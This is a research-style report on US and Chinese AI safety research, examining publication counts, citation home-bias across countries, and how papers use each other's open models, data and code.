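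Across all subjects, 21% of the papers in ETO's database have no author information. If the same is true of safety papers, excluding those papers would raise the American share from 21% to about 27% and the Chinese share from 12% to about 15%. The ratio between the two shares would remain seven to four if both countries' papers are equally likely to lack the information, so the ratio is safer to quote than either percentage.

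The break between editions is easy to miss because the change log in the Almanac's documentation stops in November 2023, and the big revision appears only in the underlying database's log, under October 2025. ETO also played down an earlier difference. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, it wrote that American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points relative to European authors" among top-cited papers and that this might not mean anything, although the published American figure had gone from 58% to 44%. ETO may have been comparing against recalculated figures for the earlier years, in which case the old percentages were already out of date by then.

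Growth within a single edition is a more reliable measure of change, because ETO applied the same rules to every year. Chinese output in 2024 was 4.65 times its 2019 level and American output was 1.66 times, so Chinese output nearly tripled relative to American output. ETO's latest two years are always incomplete, so the exact figure will change as records are added, but the missing records would have to be overwhelmingly American to reverse a difference that large.

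### Concordia's monthly counts

Concordia AI's hand-picked list of Chinese papers on frontier models also shows rapid growth. *The State of AI Safety in China* gives an average of 6 papers a month for the seven months from April 2023 and nearly 15 a month for the following six months. EconoTimes gives about 36 papers for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026.

Monthly output appears to have risen more than ninefold in about three years, but the early figures are averages over several months and the later ones are for single months, which vary more. If papers came out independently of each other, chance alone would often move a monthly total of 36 by about six in either direction. Preprints also bunch around conference deadlines. The increase from 36 to 57 is probably too big to be noise, but 58% is not a reliable estimate of the growth rate.

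Changes in Concordia's selection rules could also explain some of the increase since 2024, but not the jump from 6 to nearly 15, because Concordia drew both averages from one dataset and published them in the same report.

On the steady-growth estimate, ETO's database holds about 175 Chinese safety papers for an average month of 2024, roughly twelve times as many as Concordia was finding that spring. Concordia's narrower subject rule accounts for much of the gap, and its requirement of a substantial Chinese contribution probably removes some papers as well. Without a matching American count, the figure of 57 papers a month doesn't show whether China is catching up.

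### The key research groups

Concordia calls the senior researchers at the end of an author list "anchor" authors. It counted a research group as "key" only if the group had at least one anchor author with three or more of the papers.

Eleven groups qualified in 2024, including two each at Tsinghua, Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, one at Fudan University, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, Microsoft Research Asia and ByteDance's responsible AI team. Concordia dropped five groups from its 2023 list of 13 because they had published too little relevant work since. It merged two Tsinghua groups because Professor Huang Minlie led the work at both, and added four new ones.

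The anchor rule favours laboratories where one professor is last author on every paper. One professor with three last-author papers is enough to form a key group, but a department where three professors each supervise two papers doesn't qualify, even though it has published twice as many.

Concordia also tried to judge the groups' quality. Six of the eleven had an anchor author with a best-paper award or nomination from a major machine-learning conference. Seven had one on a list of the top 2% of scientists in each field, which Stanford researchers compiled from citation data. Eight groups had at least one of the two honours, and five had both. Concordia took this as a sign that the groups' future safety research was likely to be good, though it called the measures "incomplete and lagging". They reflect whole careers, and someone can make the citation list entirely through work on computer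 vision.

Of the 28 key groups in the 2026 report, 20 are at universities, according to EconoTimes. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one paper in ten, which would be five or six papers in a month like April 2026. Between the two reports, the number of key groups rose about two and a half times, from 11 to 28, while the number of papers a month nearly quadrupled. The field may have broadened, but if a group still needs three papers to count as key, many would have qualified because everyone was publishing more.

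## Whether each country cites the other less than expected

In AI research as a whole, American and Chinese papers cite each other less than expected given how much each country publishes. The size of the shortfall is less clear, as is whether American or Chinese authors are more inclined to cite their own country's papers. Nobody has measured any of this for safety papers, so all the studies here cover either AI in general or a wider range of science.

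### Baseline and home preference

The baseline is the share of citations that a country's papers would receive if authors ignored nationality. Researchers usually estimate it from the country's share of the papers that anyone could have cited. Home preference is how much more often a country's papers cite domestic work than the baseline predicts. If *h* is the share of a country's references that go to its own papers and *b* is the baseline, home preference can take three forms:

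| Measure | Formula | Result if *h* = 50% and *b* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | *h* − *b* | 30 percentage points |
| Ratio | *h* ÷ *b* | 2.5 |
| Odds ratio | [*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)] ÷ [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] | 4 |

The same formulas work for foreign citations. If Chinese papers make up 20% of the literature but receive 10% of American references, the ratio is 0.5, and American authors cite Chinese work half as often as expected.

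The choice of formula affects comparisons between large and small countries. Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, point out that the ratio depends heavily on a country's size. A country with 1% of the world's papers could in principle reach a ratio of 100, while a country with 40% can't exceed 2.5 even if it cites only its own work. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, but it becomes infinite for a country that cites only itself.

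Estimating the baseline is the harder problem, because China's share of the literature has grown so fast. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) reports that China's share of the world's AI papers rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025. Authors cite earlier work, so a 2025 paper draws on a literature in which China's share is smaller than it is in that year's output. A baseline taken from current output therefore predicts too many citations to Chinese work, which makes American authors seem to neglect that work more than they do and Chinese authors seem to favor it less than they do.

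### Citations at NeurIPS

Zhao and colleagues started with the 9,460 papers that NeurIPS published from 2012 to 2021. They took the references from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and looked up the authors' institutions in AMiner, a Chinese database of researchers. AMiner had no record of any author for 4,038 papers, which left 5,422. They then removed the laboratories of multinational companies such as Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Huawei, because authors there rarely say which office they work in. Finally, they dropped papers from outside China, the United States and Europe, along with papers whose authors came from more than one of these regions. This left 1,792 papers, 19% of the original set.

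| Citing papers | References to American papers | References to Chinese papers | All other references |
|---|---|---|---|
| American (60% of the set) | 41% | 9% | 50% |
| Chinese (34% of the set) | 34% | 21% | 45% |

Chinese papers made up 34% of the set but received only 9% of the references in American papers. American papers made up 60% of the set and received 34% of the references in Chinese papers. American papers also cited European work more often than Chinese work, although the set contained six times as many Chinese papers as European ones.

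Zhao and colleagues stopped at these comparisons, but some simple arithmetic on their percentages goes further. American papers cited 4.6 American works for every Chinese one (41 ÷ 9), while Chinese papers cited 1.6 (34 ÷ 21). If both groups had chosen from the same literature and ignored nationality, the two figures would be equal, whatever that literature contained. In fact the American figure is about 2.8 times the Chinese one:

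(41 × 21) ÷ (9 × 34) ≈ 2.8

This is also an odds ratio, but it compares the two groups of authors with each other, so it needs no baseline. Some errors also cancel out. For example, if AMiner recognises Chinese authors more reliably than American ones, it inflates the 9% and the 21% by the same factor, which leaves the result unchanged.

The figure of 2.8 points to a separation between the two communities, but determining which is more inward-looking requires a baseline, the number of American papers available to cite for each Chinese one. Dividing 4.6 by this baseline gives the American home preference, and dividing the baseline by 1.6 gives the Chinese one.

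| American papers available per Chinese paper | American home preference | Chinese home preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (the set's own 60:34) | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

If the baseline is the set's own mix of American and Chinese papers, American authors strongly favour domestic work and Chinese authors hardly do. If the baseline is three American papers for every Chinese one, Chinese authors show the stronger preference. The two preferences are equal at about 2.7 to one.

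The true baseline is probably higher than 60:34. Zhao and colleagues note that the works cited can be older than the NeurIPS papers citing them, and so are less likely to be Chinese. They also suspect that relying on AMiner gave them too many Chinese papers. Chinese institutions produced 13.6% of all NeurIPS papers in 2020 and 17.5% in 2021, far below the 34% in the filtered set, though excluding other countries and the multinationals would also have raised that share. None of this shows whether the true baseline is above or below 2.7, so the data don't show which country's authors favour their own work more.

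The 2.8 has its own weakness, because it assumes that both groups were choosing from the same literature. Chinese output at NeurIPS was growing quickly, so the Chinese papers are probably newer on average and had more Chinese work to cite. Suppose that six American works were available for every Chinese one in the early years, and two for every Chinese one later. If half the American papers and 80% of the Chinese papers came from the later years, the calculation would give 1.3 even if nationality had no effect on what was cited. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that timing could account for part of the separation, though probably not all of it.

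Removing papers with authors in both countries makes the communities look further apart, because these papers seem especially likely to cite work from both. But some American university laboratories consist largely or entirely of Chinese students, and Zhao and colleagues think counting these laboratories as American may hide some of the division.

Language processing, a branch of AI, has a similar pattern. In *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research*, Rungta, Singh and colleagues (2022) analysed about 70,000 papers and calculated how each country's references were divided among countries. Each of the ten largest producers cited its own work most. All ten also cited the United States, Britain, Germany and Canada heavily, but they didn't all cite China heavily. References became more evenly spread between 2000 and 2021, as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country receives an equal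 share, fell from 0.60 to 0.39. Rungta and colleagues didn't correct for how much each country published, so the change could simply reflect more papers from countries that used to publish few.

### A comparison with random networks

The citation network that Gallo and colleagues built from OpenAlex covers far more papers. Their baseline is a null model, a randomised network that keeps chosen totals fixed. For each year they built it as follows:

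1. They recorded how many other countries each country was linked to, and how many citations it gave and received in total.
2. They looked for the most random set of networks in which every country keeps those two totals on average. "Most random" has an exact meaning here: they maximised entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over all the possible networks, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the totals.
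3. They drew 500 networks from the result. The average number of citations between two countries across these networks is the expected number.
4. They calculated a z-score, *z* = (observed − expected) ÷ standard deviation, where the standard deviation measures how much the number varies across the 500 networks.

A negative z-score means that two countries exchange fewer citations than expected from their totals. Gallo and colleagues found that between 2000 and 2021 the United States and China fell further and further below expectation in both citations and co-authored papers.

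Citations between the two countries fell relative to the expected number even as the raw count rose. Since 2008 the United States and China have exchanged more AI citations than any other pair of countries. As an invented example, suppose the expected number grows from 1,000 to 10,000 while the observed number grows from 900 to 6,000. Observed citations have then increased almost sevenfold but dropped from 90% of the expected number to 60%.

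The model leaves out domestic citations, so it doesn't measure whether authors favor work from their own country. It shows that the United States and China exchange fewer citations with each other than expected, given how many each exchanges with all foreign countries. This could happen if Americans cited British work instead of Chinese work, without citing any more American work. The measure also adds both directions together, so it can't show which country's authors cite the other country less than expected.

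Gallo and colleagues found that the largest producers of AI research, not just the United States and China, were mostly diverging from one another, as were the most productive countries within Europe. However, the United States grew closer to Britain and Germany, so size alone doesn't seem to cause divergence. Some of the gap between the United States and China may still come from something large research systems share, such as having many partners among smaller countries.

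In this model, the standard deviation for a pair of countries with many citations is almost as large as the expected number of citations. The z-score is therefore roughly the observed number divided by the expected number, minus one, so it can hardly fall below −1 even if the two countries stop citing each other altogether. Gallo and colleagues recognise that the model's large variance makes its z-scores small. When they repeated the analysis without the variation that comes from countries' totals changing between random networks, the divergence between the United States and China became more significant.

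They also tried a different null model, which shuffles the real network. It takes two citations, say an American paper citing a British one and a Chinese paper citing a German one, and swaps the cited papers, so each country still gives and receives the same number of citations. Compared with 1,000 such networks for each year, the United States and China were still diverging.

However, this method works poorly for the links with the most citations. To avoid bias, it accepts a swap between two links with a probability of one divided by the product of their citation counts. For two links of 1,000 citations each, that is one chance in a million. The citations between the United States and China are therefore among the hardest to shuffle. Incomplete shuffling would probably leave the expected number of citations too close to the observed number, which would hide a gap rather than create one.

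Another of the paper's findings is less robust. In the main model, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel were growing closer to both the United States and China, but in the shuffled networks no country was.

### Home preference in larger collections

Another approach looks at where a country's citations come from. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* found that Chinese AI papers receive a larger share of their citations from within their own country, and suggests that this may be an "audience effect" rather than a sign of quality. A country with more researchers has more potential readers at home, so without a baseline the figures can't separate home preference from size.

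Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, did subtract a baseline, though for science as a whole. They took 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals from 2000 to 2021 and counted 202 million citations to them. For each country they calculated:

home bias = share of its citations that come from home − its share of the world's papers

Chinese articles received 57.2% of their citations from China, and American articles received 37.1% from the United States. Subtracting each country's share of papers gives a home bias of 42.3 percentage points for China, the largest of any major country, and 15.9 for the United States. China's bias had been rising since 2000, and it was no less unusual after adjusting for distance, language and research field.

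Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They reshuffled the citations among some 45 million papers from 1980 to 2025, preserving how many references each paper made, how many citations it received, and the years of publication. Chinese authors still cited domestic work more often than in the reshuffled network, but the ratio of observed to expected domestic citations had been falling for about fifteen years. They concluded that China's home preference was no stronger than other major countries'.

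The papers may report opposite trends because one measures home preference as a difference and the other as a ratio. For example, if China's share of the world's papers rises from 5% to 25% while the domestic share of its citations rises from 35% to 65%, home preference increases when measured by the difference, which grows from 30 to 40 percentage points, but decreases when measured by the ratio, which falls from 7 to 2.6. Both papers would be correct on these invented numbers.

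Their disagreement about China's rank is harder to explain. Deng and colleagues compared countries by the ratio, which has a lower ceiling for large countries, so China's ratio was likely to look low beside Britain's or Germany's. But the figures from Qiu and colleagues imply that China had 14.9% of the world's papers and the United States 21.2%, which gives ratios of 3.8 and 1.8. China therefore has the stronger home preference in Qiu and colleagues' data on either formula.

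The baselines also differ. Deng and colleagues fixed the number of citations each paper received. If Chinese papers receive extra citations because Chinese authors favour them, those citations also raise the expected number, so the comparison understates the preference. This may be why they found so little preference, but the two collections of papers differ too much to be sure.

"Home bias" is a slightly misleading name, because the figure also depends on how often foreign authors cite a country's papers. Suppose Chinese papers receive 160 citations from Chinese authors and 100 from foreign authors, so that 62% are domestic. If foreign authors cite them half as often, the domestic share rises to 76%, even though Chinese authors cite them as often as before.

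Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured citations in each direction separately in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*. They modelled citations between cities using 39 million journal articles from 2000 to 2022, excluding self-citations. In their model, the expected number of citations rises with both cities' output and the cited city's general ability to attract citations, and falls with distance. Whatever remains is one country's preference for citing another. American and Chinese authors both strongly preferred domestic work. Chinese authors also had a much stronger preference for citing American work than American authors had for citing Chinese work, which was almost zero.

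The model measures each preference against the citing country's average across all 95 countries, so that last result, a value near zero, means that Americans treated China like a typical country, not that they ignored Chinese papers. This baseline also helps explain why Chinese authors seem to over-cite American work here but under-cite it at NeurIPS, where the comparison was with the American share of the papers. The data contain only journal articles, so they leave out the conferences where much AI research appears.

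Patents, which also cite earlier work, show less sign of a split. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined patents granted up to 2023 and found that technological links between the two countries were persisting and in some respects strengthening. Chinese AI inventors relied more on recent American technology than American inventors did on Chinese technology. Patents and papers may have moved in different directions, but the apparent difference could also be another effect of the baseline, since Gallo and colleagues also found growing numbers of citations.

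### Why authors under-cite foreign work

Some of the separation arises because American and Chinese researchers often work on different subjects, which gives them less reason to cite each other. Zhao and colleagues give the example of tracking many people through video, an active subject in China that North American researchers have tended to avoid since critics drew attention to the misuse of biometric data. CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* reports a similar divide among influential papers, with Chinese work over-represented in computer vision and in AI for surveillance and industry, and American work in deep-learning algorithms and in AI ethics and safety.

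But differences in topic can't explain the whole gap. Deep Forests, a general learning method from Nanjing University, had more than 600 citations by 2022, most of them Chinese, although nothing about the subject is specific to China. Topic differences are also a poor explanation for the gap's growth. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* compared the keywords of American and Chinese papers and found that the time lag between their topics had disappeared by 2018, whereas the gap that Gallo and colleagues measured kept widening until 2021. Keywords are an imprecise measure, though, because two papers on "reinforcement learning" may have little in common.

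American researchers may also cite Chinese papers less because they think the papers are worse, and they may sometimes be right. The best test comes from chemistry, a field in which China has long been strong. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2023), in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, followed 751 of the world's most productive chemists outside the United States, 156 of them in China. American researchers cited the Chinese chemists' articles half as often as articles by chemists in other countries. Among articles of similar observable quality, the shortfall was 28%, so quality seems to account for a little under half of the gap. The rest wasn't due only to Chinese chemists working in subfields that Americans seldom cite.

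The same study offers some evidence that the shortfall depends on whether the citing and cited researchers share personal and professional networks. The shortfall was only half as large for Chinese chemists who had trained in the United States, and it was absent among American-based authors with Chinese names. Chemists with Chinese names who worked outside China did not have a similar shortfall either, which makes ethnic prejudice an unlikely cause.

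AI researchers have separate circles too. Zhao and colleagues report that Chinese researchers at conferences often talk and eat apart from Europeans and North Americans, and mention a prominent professor who publicly advised students to skip talks by Chinese authors. These are anecdotes, but they fit the results from chemistry. However, when Wu and colleagues traced 8,179 scientists who changed country, they found that the scientists' collaborators changed a great deal but the origin of their citations changed only slightly. Perhaps training abroad early in a career builds contacts that a later move doesn't, or the Americans who hire Chinese students may choose those whose work they already know.

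The effect of language on citations is hard to separate from the effect of personal contact. NeurIPS papers are in English, so Americans can read them, but a talk given in a second language may attract fewer readers to the paper. US-based authors with Chinese names may cite more Chinese work because they know the researchers, or because they can follow discussions in Chinese. China's home bias hardly changed in the data from Qiu and colleagues after controlling for how closely related two countries' languages are, though language similarity is a crude measure of whether a particular scientist can follow a particular paper.

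These explanations concern foreign authors who cite Chinese work too little, but Chinese authors may also cite each other too much. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some domestic citations are favours to colleagues or to senior people who influence grants and promotions. They found that in countries with a strong home bias, domestic citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic. They didn't directly test whether favours were the cause, and their evidence covers all of science.

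### Applying the results to safety

AI research as a whole is a poor guide to the baseline for safety research. China publishes more AI papers than the United States, but ETO's data show 1.75 American safety papers for every Chinese one. The ratio also varies by subject. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 389 American papers and 60 Chinese ones on bias in AI, or 6.5 to one. The ratio changes quickly, too. Assuming each country's safety output grew steadily, there were about 3.3 American papers per Chinese one in 2019 and 1.2 in 2024. A study of safety citations would therefore have to match each reference to the literature of its own year.

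The separation at NeurIPS could still carry over to safety research, because the 2.8 doesn't depend on the baseline, but only if safety researchers are divided by topic about as much as other AI researchers. They may well be in a broad safety corpus, because China has come much closer to the United States in robustness than in interpretability. The division is probably smaller in research on frontier models, where Cognitive Revolution reported Chinese papers that closely matched Western ones.

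A more serious obstacle is that Zhao and colleagues' percentages and Gallo and colleagues' trend cover papers only through 2021, before ChatGPT's release and before most of the Chinese safety papers in ETO's data. Newer evidence about AI researchers points to less separation, at least in the tools they use. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that American and Chinese researchers engaged with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates.

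The NeurIPS percentages don't include company researchers, who are very important in safety. Authors at Google or Tencent may cite differently from university researchers, but nobody knows in which direction. The field is also small enough that an American safety researcher could plausibly get to know most of the 28 key Chinese groups on Concordia AI's list, which would be impossible for Chinese AI research as a whole. If familiarity matters as much as it seems to in chemistry, a few visits or shared workshops could noticeably change who cites whom.

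If the NeurIPS separation applied to safety, and authors in both countries favored work from their own country to the same degree, then at ETO's ratio of 1.75 to one, American safety papers would cite about three American safety papers for each Chinese one. Chinese safety papers would cite American and Chinese work about equally. Checking the reference lists of a few dozen Chinese papers on frontier models would be enough for a first test.

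## Citing a paper and building on its models, data and code

A citation count gives every reference the same weight, whether the citing paper builds an experiment on the earlier work or mentions it once in the introduction. The difference matters in AI safety because researchers often experiment on models that another organisation trained and released.

*Breaking Bad* (2026) audits how far researchers can push large language models towards unsafe answers by intervening in their internals. Its reference list includes a survey of interpretability research, a paper on a steering method called representation engineering, a dataset for detecting toxicity in conversations with chatbots, and the download page for Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each entry takes up one line, even though the audit needed models to test and could have been done without the survey.

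### Four things a reference can record

| What the citing authors did | Example | What they would lose without the earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged an idea | *R²AI* citing the "Guaranteed Safe AI" agenda | Some context, or part of an argument |
| Compared their method with an earlier one | Measuring a new jailbreak defence against a published one | A point of comparison |
| Tested on a benchmark | Running a chatbot through SALAD-Bench, a set of safety questions from the Shanghai AI Lab | The questions and the scoring |
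| Ran or modified a released model | Fine-tuning Llama, an open model from the American company Meta | The experiment, unless another model would do |

The last two rows involve open artifacts, things that somebody released for others to download and use. The order of the rows is only a rough guide to dependence. AI research would look very different without the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. But nobody can withdraw a published idea the way a company can stop releasing new models.

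One reference can also record several of these acts. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers also used Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta built from Llama, to detect harmful answers. They cite the same 2024 paper for the models they tested and for this classifier, which was one of their measurement tools.

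### How citations overstate and understate use

Most papers that cite a model don't use it. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined how scientists use foundation models, the large pretrained systems that people adapt to many tasks. They found that counting citations over the past five years overestimates adoption by 160%, which means that about 260 papers cited a model for every 100 that ran or modified one.

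A model's name in a paper's title or abstract is better evidence that the paper used the model, though still weak. For the CSET report *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named each of eight families of open models in the title or abstract. Of the 516 different papers, only 242 used a model in a way that required its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Many of the others did not use the model at all.

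Citations can also miss real use. *Breaking Bad* cites web pages for Qwen3-32B and Meta's models, so ETO's database would record the survey but omit both countries' models.

Papers sometimes use a model or tool without listing it in their references. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) had a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, label 3,000 passages of text, and then trained the study's own software on those labels. The whole analysis depends on the labels, but the reference list has no entry for the model. Trišović and colleagues tried out a document converter called Marker, which they mention in their text but reference only with a web address in a footnote.

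Derivative models cause a different problem, because a count by developer can miss the model they were built from. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), a study of whether open models help with harmful requests, lists one of its five models as "DeepSeek R1 32B" and gives DeepSeek as the developer. DeepSeek made that version by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Both companies are Chinese, so the country is the same either way. But DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version is a fine-tuned Llama, so a count by developer would record a Chinese model and miss the American one.

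Jin and colleagues collected test results for 1,981 open models of American or Chinese origin, of which 1,792 were derivatives that other people had made from the official releases. They assigned each derivative to the country of its base model where the lineage was clear. This is a sensible way to trace dependence, but it doesn't credit whoever did the fine-tuning.

People may also choose not to mention a tool they used. Jin and colleagues found that American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, even though researchers at American companies mention the Chinese models in their papers. They suspect that legal review and geopolitical caution discourage companies from disclosing that they use Chinese models. If so, the patents understate how much American inventors use these models.

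### Telling use from mention in half a million papers

The method that Trišović and colleagues developed at MIT FutureTech, a research group on the economics of computing, is the most detailed attempt to separate these acts. They started with 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 and found 522,248 papers that cited them. For each of the 1.4 million places where a paper cited a model, they gave three sentences of the surrounding text to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, which chose one of three labels:

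- background, if the paper only discussed the model;
- use, if the researchers ran the model without changing its weights;
- customisation, if they trained it further.

They counted a paper as adopting a model if at least one sentence had either of the last two labels. This rule makes small errors add up. When they checked the labels by hand, GPT-4.1-mini had mistaken 2.8% of background sentences for use and 1.8% for customisation, so each background sentence had a 4.6% chance of making its paper look like an adopter. For a paper with ten such sentences, the chance of at least one mistake is

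1 − (1 − 0.046)¹⁰ ≈ 38%

To correct for this, they hand-checked papers in which exactly one sentence had an adoption label and then applied Bayes' rule:

P(false adopter) = P(false adopter | one label) × P(one label) ÷ P(one label | false adopter)

Suppose that 12% of papers with ten citing sentences have exactly one adoption label, and that half of those labels are wrong (both figures are invented). Then 6% of these papers would be counted as adopters because of a single wrong label. Given the 4.6% error rate, about 80% of false adopters with ten citing sentences would have exactly one wrong label, so false adopters would make up 0.06 ÷ 0.80, or 7.5%, of these papers. The researchers would subtract them from the total. Without such corrections, they would have overestimated adoption by 22% and customisation by 124%.

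The method can't detect when a paper uses models, data or code without citing them. It also misses a model that a paper cites once in the introduction and later uses under its name alone. These gaps probably matter more for recent language models, because people often know them by name and many have no paper to cite.

*Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science* (Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson, 2026) used the same database to compare the two countries from 2012 to 2024. It found that American and Chinese papers together accounted for about 53% of all adoptions over the last five years. The two countries' totals were similar over the period, but China pulled well ahead in 2024. It led in customisation as well as ordinary use, which matters because fine-tuning often takes considerable data, skill and computing power.

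By 2024 the models in American papers were on average 2.2 times as large as those in Chinese papers. American papers that adopted a model also had more scientific impact than Chinese papers that did, even when the models were of similar size, though part of this difference may be an audience effect.

All four facts are about the researchers' country, not the model's. If a Chinese hospital and an American one both fine-tune the same American image model, each adds one adoption to its own country's total. China's lead could therefore reflect heavy reliance on American models or heavy use of Chinese ones.

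The dates make the first possibility more likely for those years. In every field that Trišović and colleagues studied, researchers typically used models at least three years old. A typical 2024 paper would have used a model from 2021 or earlier, before Alibaba released Qwen in 2023. Vision models also made up 62% of all use, and they can be hard to assign to one country. ResNet, one of the most popular, came from Microsoft Research Asia.

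### WIRED's count at NeurIPS 2025

In January 2026, WIRED magazine published an analysis of papers from the previous month's NeurIPS conference. WIRED used OpenAI's Codex, an AI programming agent, to read 5,290 papers. NeurIPS (2025) reports accepting the same number out of 21,575 submissions, so the analysis covered every accepted paper.

| What WIRED counted | Papers |
|---|---|
| Authors in both the United States and China, 2025 | 141 of 5,290 (2.7%) |
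| Authors in both countries, 2024 | 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) |
| Transformer, in papers with authors at Chinese institutions | 292 |
| Llama, in the same group of papers | 106 |
| Qwen, in papers with authors at American institutions | 63 |

It is tempting to conclude from 106 and 63 that Chinese researchers rely on American models more than the reverse. But the two figures come from groups of different sizes. If 2,000 of the papers had Chinese-institution authors and 1,200 had American ones, Llama would appear in 5.3% of the first group and Qwen in 5.3% of the second. If the group sizes were the other way round, the shares would be 8.8% and 3.2%. (Both sets of totals are invented.)

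Even those totals would not show whether researchers lean towards their own country's models. That also requires the number of American papers that use Llama and the number of Chinese papers that use Qwen. If 400 American papers used Llama, the 63 that used Qwen would be few by comparison. If 80 used Llama, American researchers would be using the two almost equally.

The 141 papers with authors in both countries further complicate the comparison because they count in both groups. In some of them, the Chinese co-authors may have chosen Qwen. If 20 of the 63 were joint papers, only 43 would show Americans using Qwen without a Chinese co-author.

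Reading errors matter too, because the counts are small. If Codex had wrongly found Qwen in 1% of 2,000 American papers, those errors would account for 20 of the 63. Codex could just as easily have missed papers that used Qwen. Dunivin's figures imply that Qwen appeared in nearly half of papers using a language model in the first half of 2026. Many NeurIPS papers don't use language models, and researchers wrote the 2025 papers about a year earlier, but 63 still seems low. Codex may have counted only the papers in which Qwen was prominent.

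The transformer figure, 292 papers, is even harder to interpret. Chinese institutions produced 17.5% of NeurIPS papers in 2021, and the same share in 2025 would be about 930 papers. Probably more than 292 of those depended on transformers, since every paper that runs Llama or Qwen does. The count probably reflects papers that discuss the design explicitly. Trišović and colleagues left the original transformer out of their database because Google had published a design rather than a pretrained model. The 106 papers therefore come closer to counting use of an American product than the 292, which show a shared intellectual foundation.

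### Whose models researchers choose

Dunivin's study does have denominators, and it is more recent than the MIT data. It covers 21 million full-text papers in all fields up to June 2026. A program searched them for the names of language models. Separate classifiers then removed false matches (such as "solar" in papers that aren't about the SOLAR language model), background mentions, and statements that the authors had used a chatbot to help write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from 2023 onwards that used a language model as a research tool or studied one.

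The most informative papers use a single family of models, because the researchers had to choose one. A paper that compares ten models includes whatever is popular. OpenAI's GPT models fell from 81% of the single-family papers in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Qwen reached 22% in 2026, while Llama peaked at 12% in 2025 and then fell to 8.6%.

Dunivin then compared papers whose first or last author worked at a Chinese institution with papers that had no visible link to China. The 2026 figures below are adjusted for research field and publication date. The last row is 100% minus the other two.

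| Model used in the paper | Chinese institution | No link to China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open model | 37.1% | 9.2% |
| Other open model | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Proprietary model | 47.9% | 72.3% |

Papers from Chinese institutions were four times as likely to use a Chinese open model, but slightly less likely to use other open models. Valuing openness more wouldn't alone explain this, because it should have led researchers in China to use more of both. Price, performance in Chinese and ease of access are all plausible reasons, but Dunivin's data can't separate them.

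These figures allow the same kind of odds ratio as the NeurIPS citations, which gave 2.8. Chinese institutions used about 2.5 Chinese open models for each other open model, and papers with no link to China used about 0.5, so the ratio is

(37.1 × 18.5) ÷ (9.2 × 15.0) ≈ 5

The divide therefore looks wider in open models than in citations. But the comparison is rough, because "no link to China" covers all other countries, not just the United States, and the other open models include French ones from Mistral.

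Dunivin found the country of a first or last author for 77% of single-family papers overall, but for only 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. The missing countries are concentrated among recent papers by authors with Chinese names. If most of those authors work in China, Chinese use of Chinese models is even higher than the table shows.

These results seem to conflict with those of Jin and colleagues, who found that American and Chinese researchers engaged with Chinese open models at similar rates. But Jin and colleagues counted model names in titles and abstracts, and Miller and colleagues found that many papers that name a model there never use it. Researchers in both countries may be equally likely to write about Qwen, while those in China may be more likely to use it as their only model. Dunivin's measure is better for studying dependence.

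Jin and colleagues also measured the use of code through forks on GitHub, a website for sharing software. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes to change it. They found that developers in the two countries forked new open-model projects at similar rates just after release, but Chinese developers kept forking them for longer and ended with a much higher total.

This result depends on a crude way of locating developers. Jin and colleagues assigned every fork made in the first 18 hours of the day (hours 0 to 17) to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub's records use Coordinated Universal Time, in which hour 17 is around midday in New York, so a fork made in Boston in the morning would count as Chinese, as would nearly every fork made during a European working day. The method may still detect sudden changes, such as a jump in forks after a new export control, but it is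 a poor guide to which country copied more code in total.

### Artifacts in safety papers

Nobody appears to have published a count of which open models safety papers use, broken down by the authors' country. The nearest figure comes from *Position* (2025), which argues that governments should require leading AI companies to release small versions of their most advanced models. It reports that more than 60 peer-reviewed studies had used Llama derivatives to develop interpretability tools, defences against jailbreaks, or methods of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The original Llama paper had about 15,800 citations by then. Dividing one number by the other would not give a usable rate, because the 60 is a minimum and excludes preprints, where much safety work appears.

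Individual papers at least show what researchers in one country use from the other's work. The cases below are examples and don't show how common each kind of use is.

Chinese researchers have built on Constitutional AI, a technique from the American company Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes how researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and the International Digital Economy Academy, an institute in Shenzhen, set out to improve the technique by combining a user's input with guidelines from a safety library. Their work extends a published idea, so it needed no continuing access to anything Anthropic controls.

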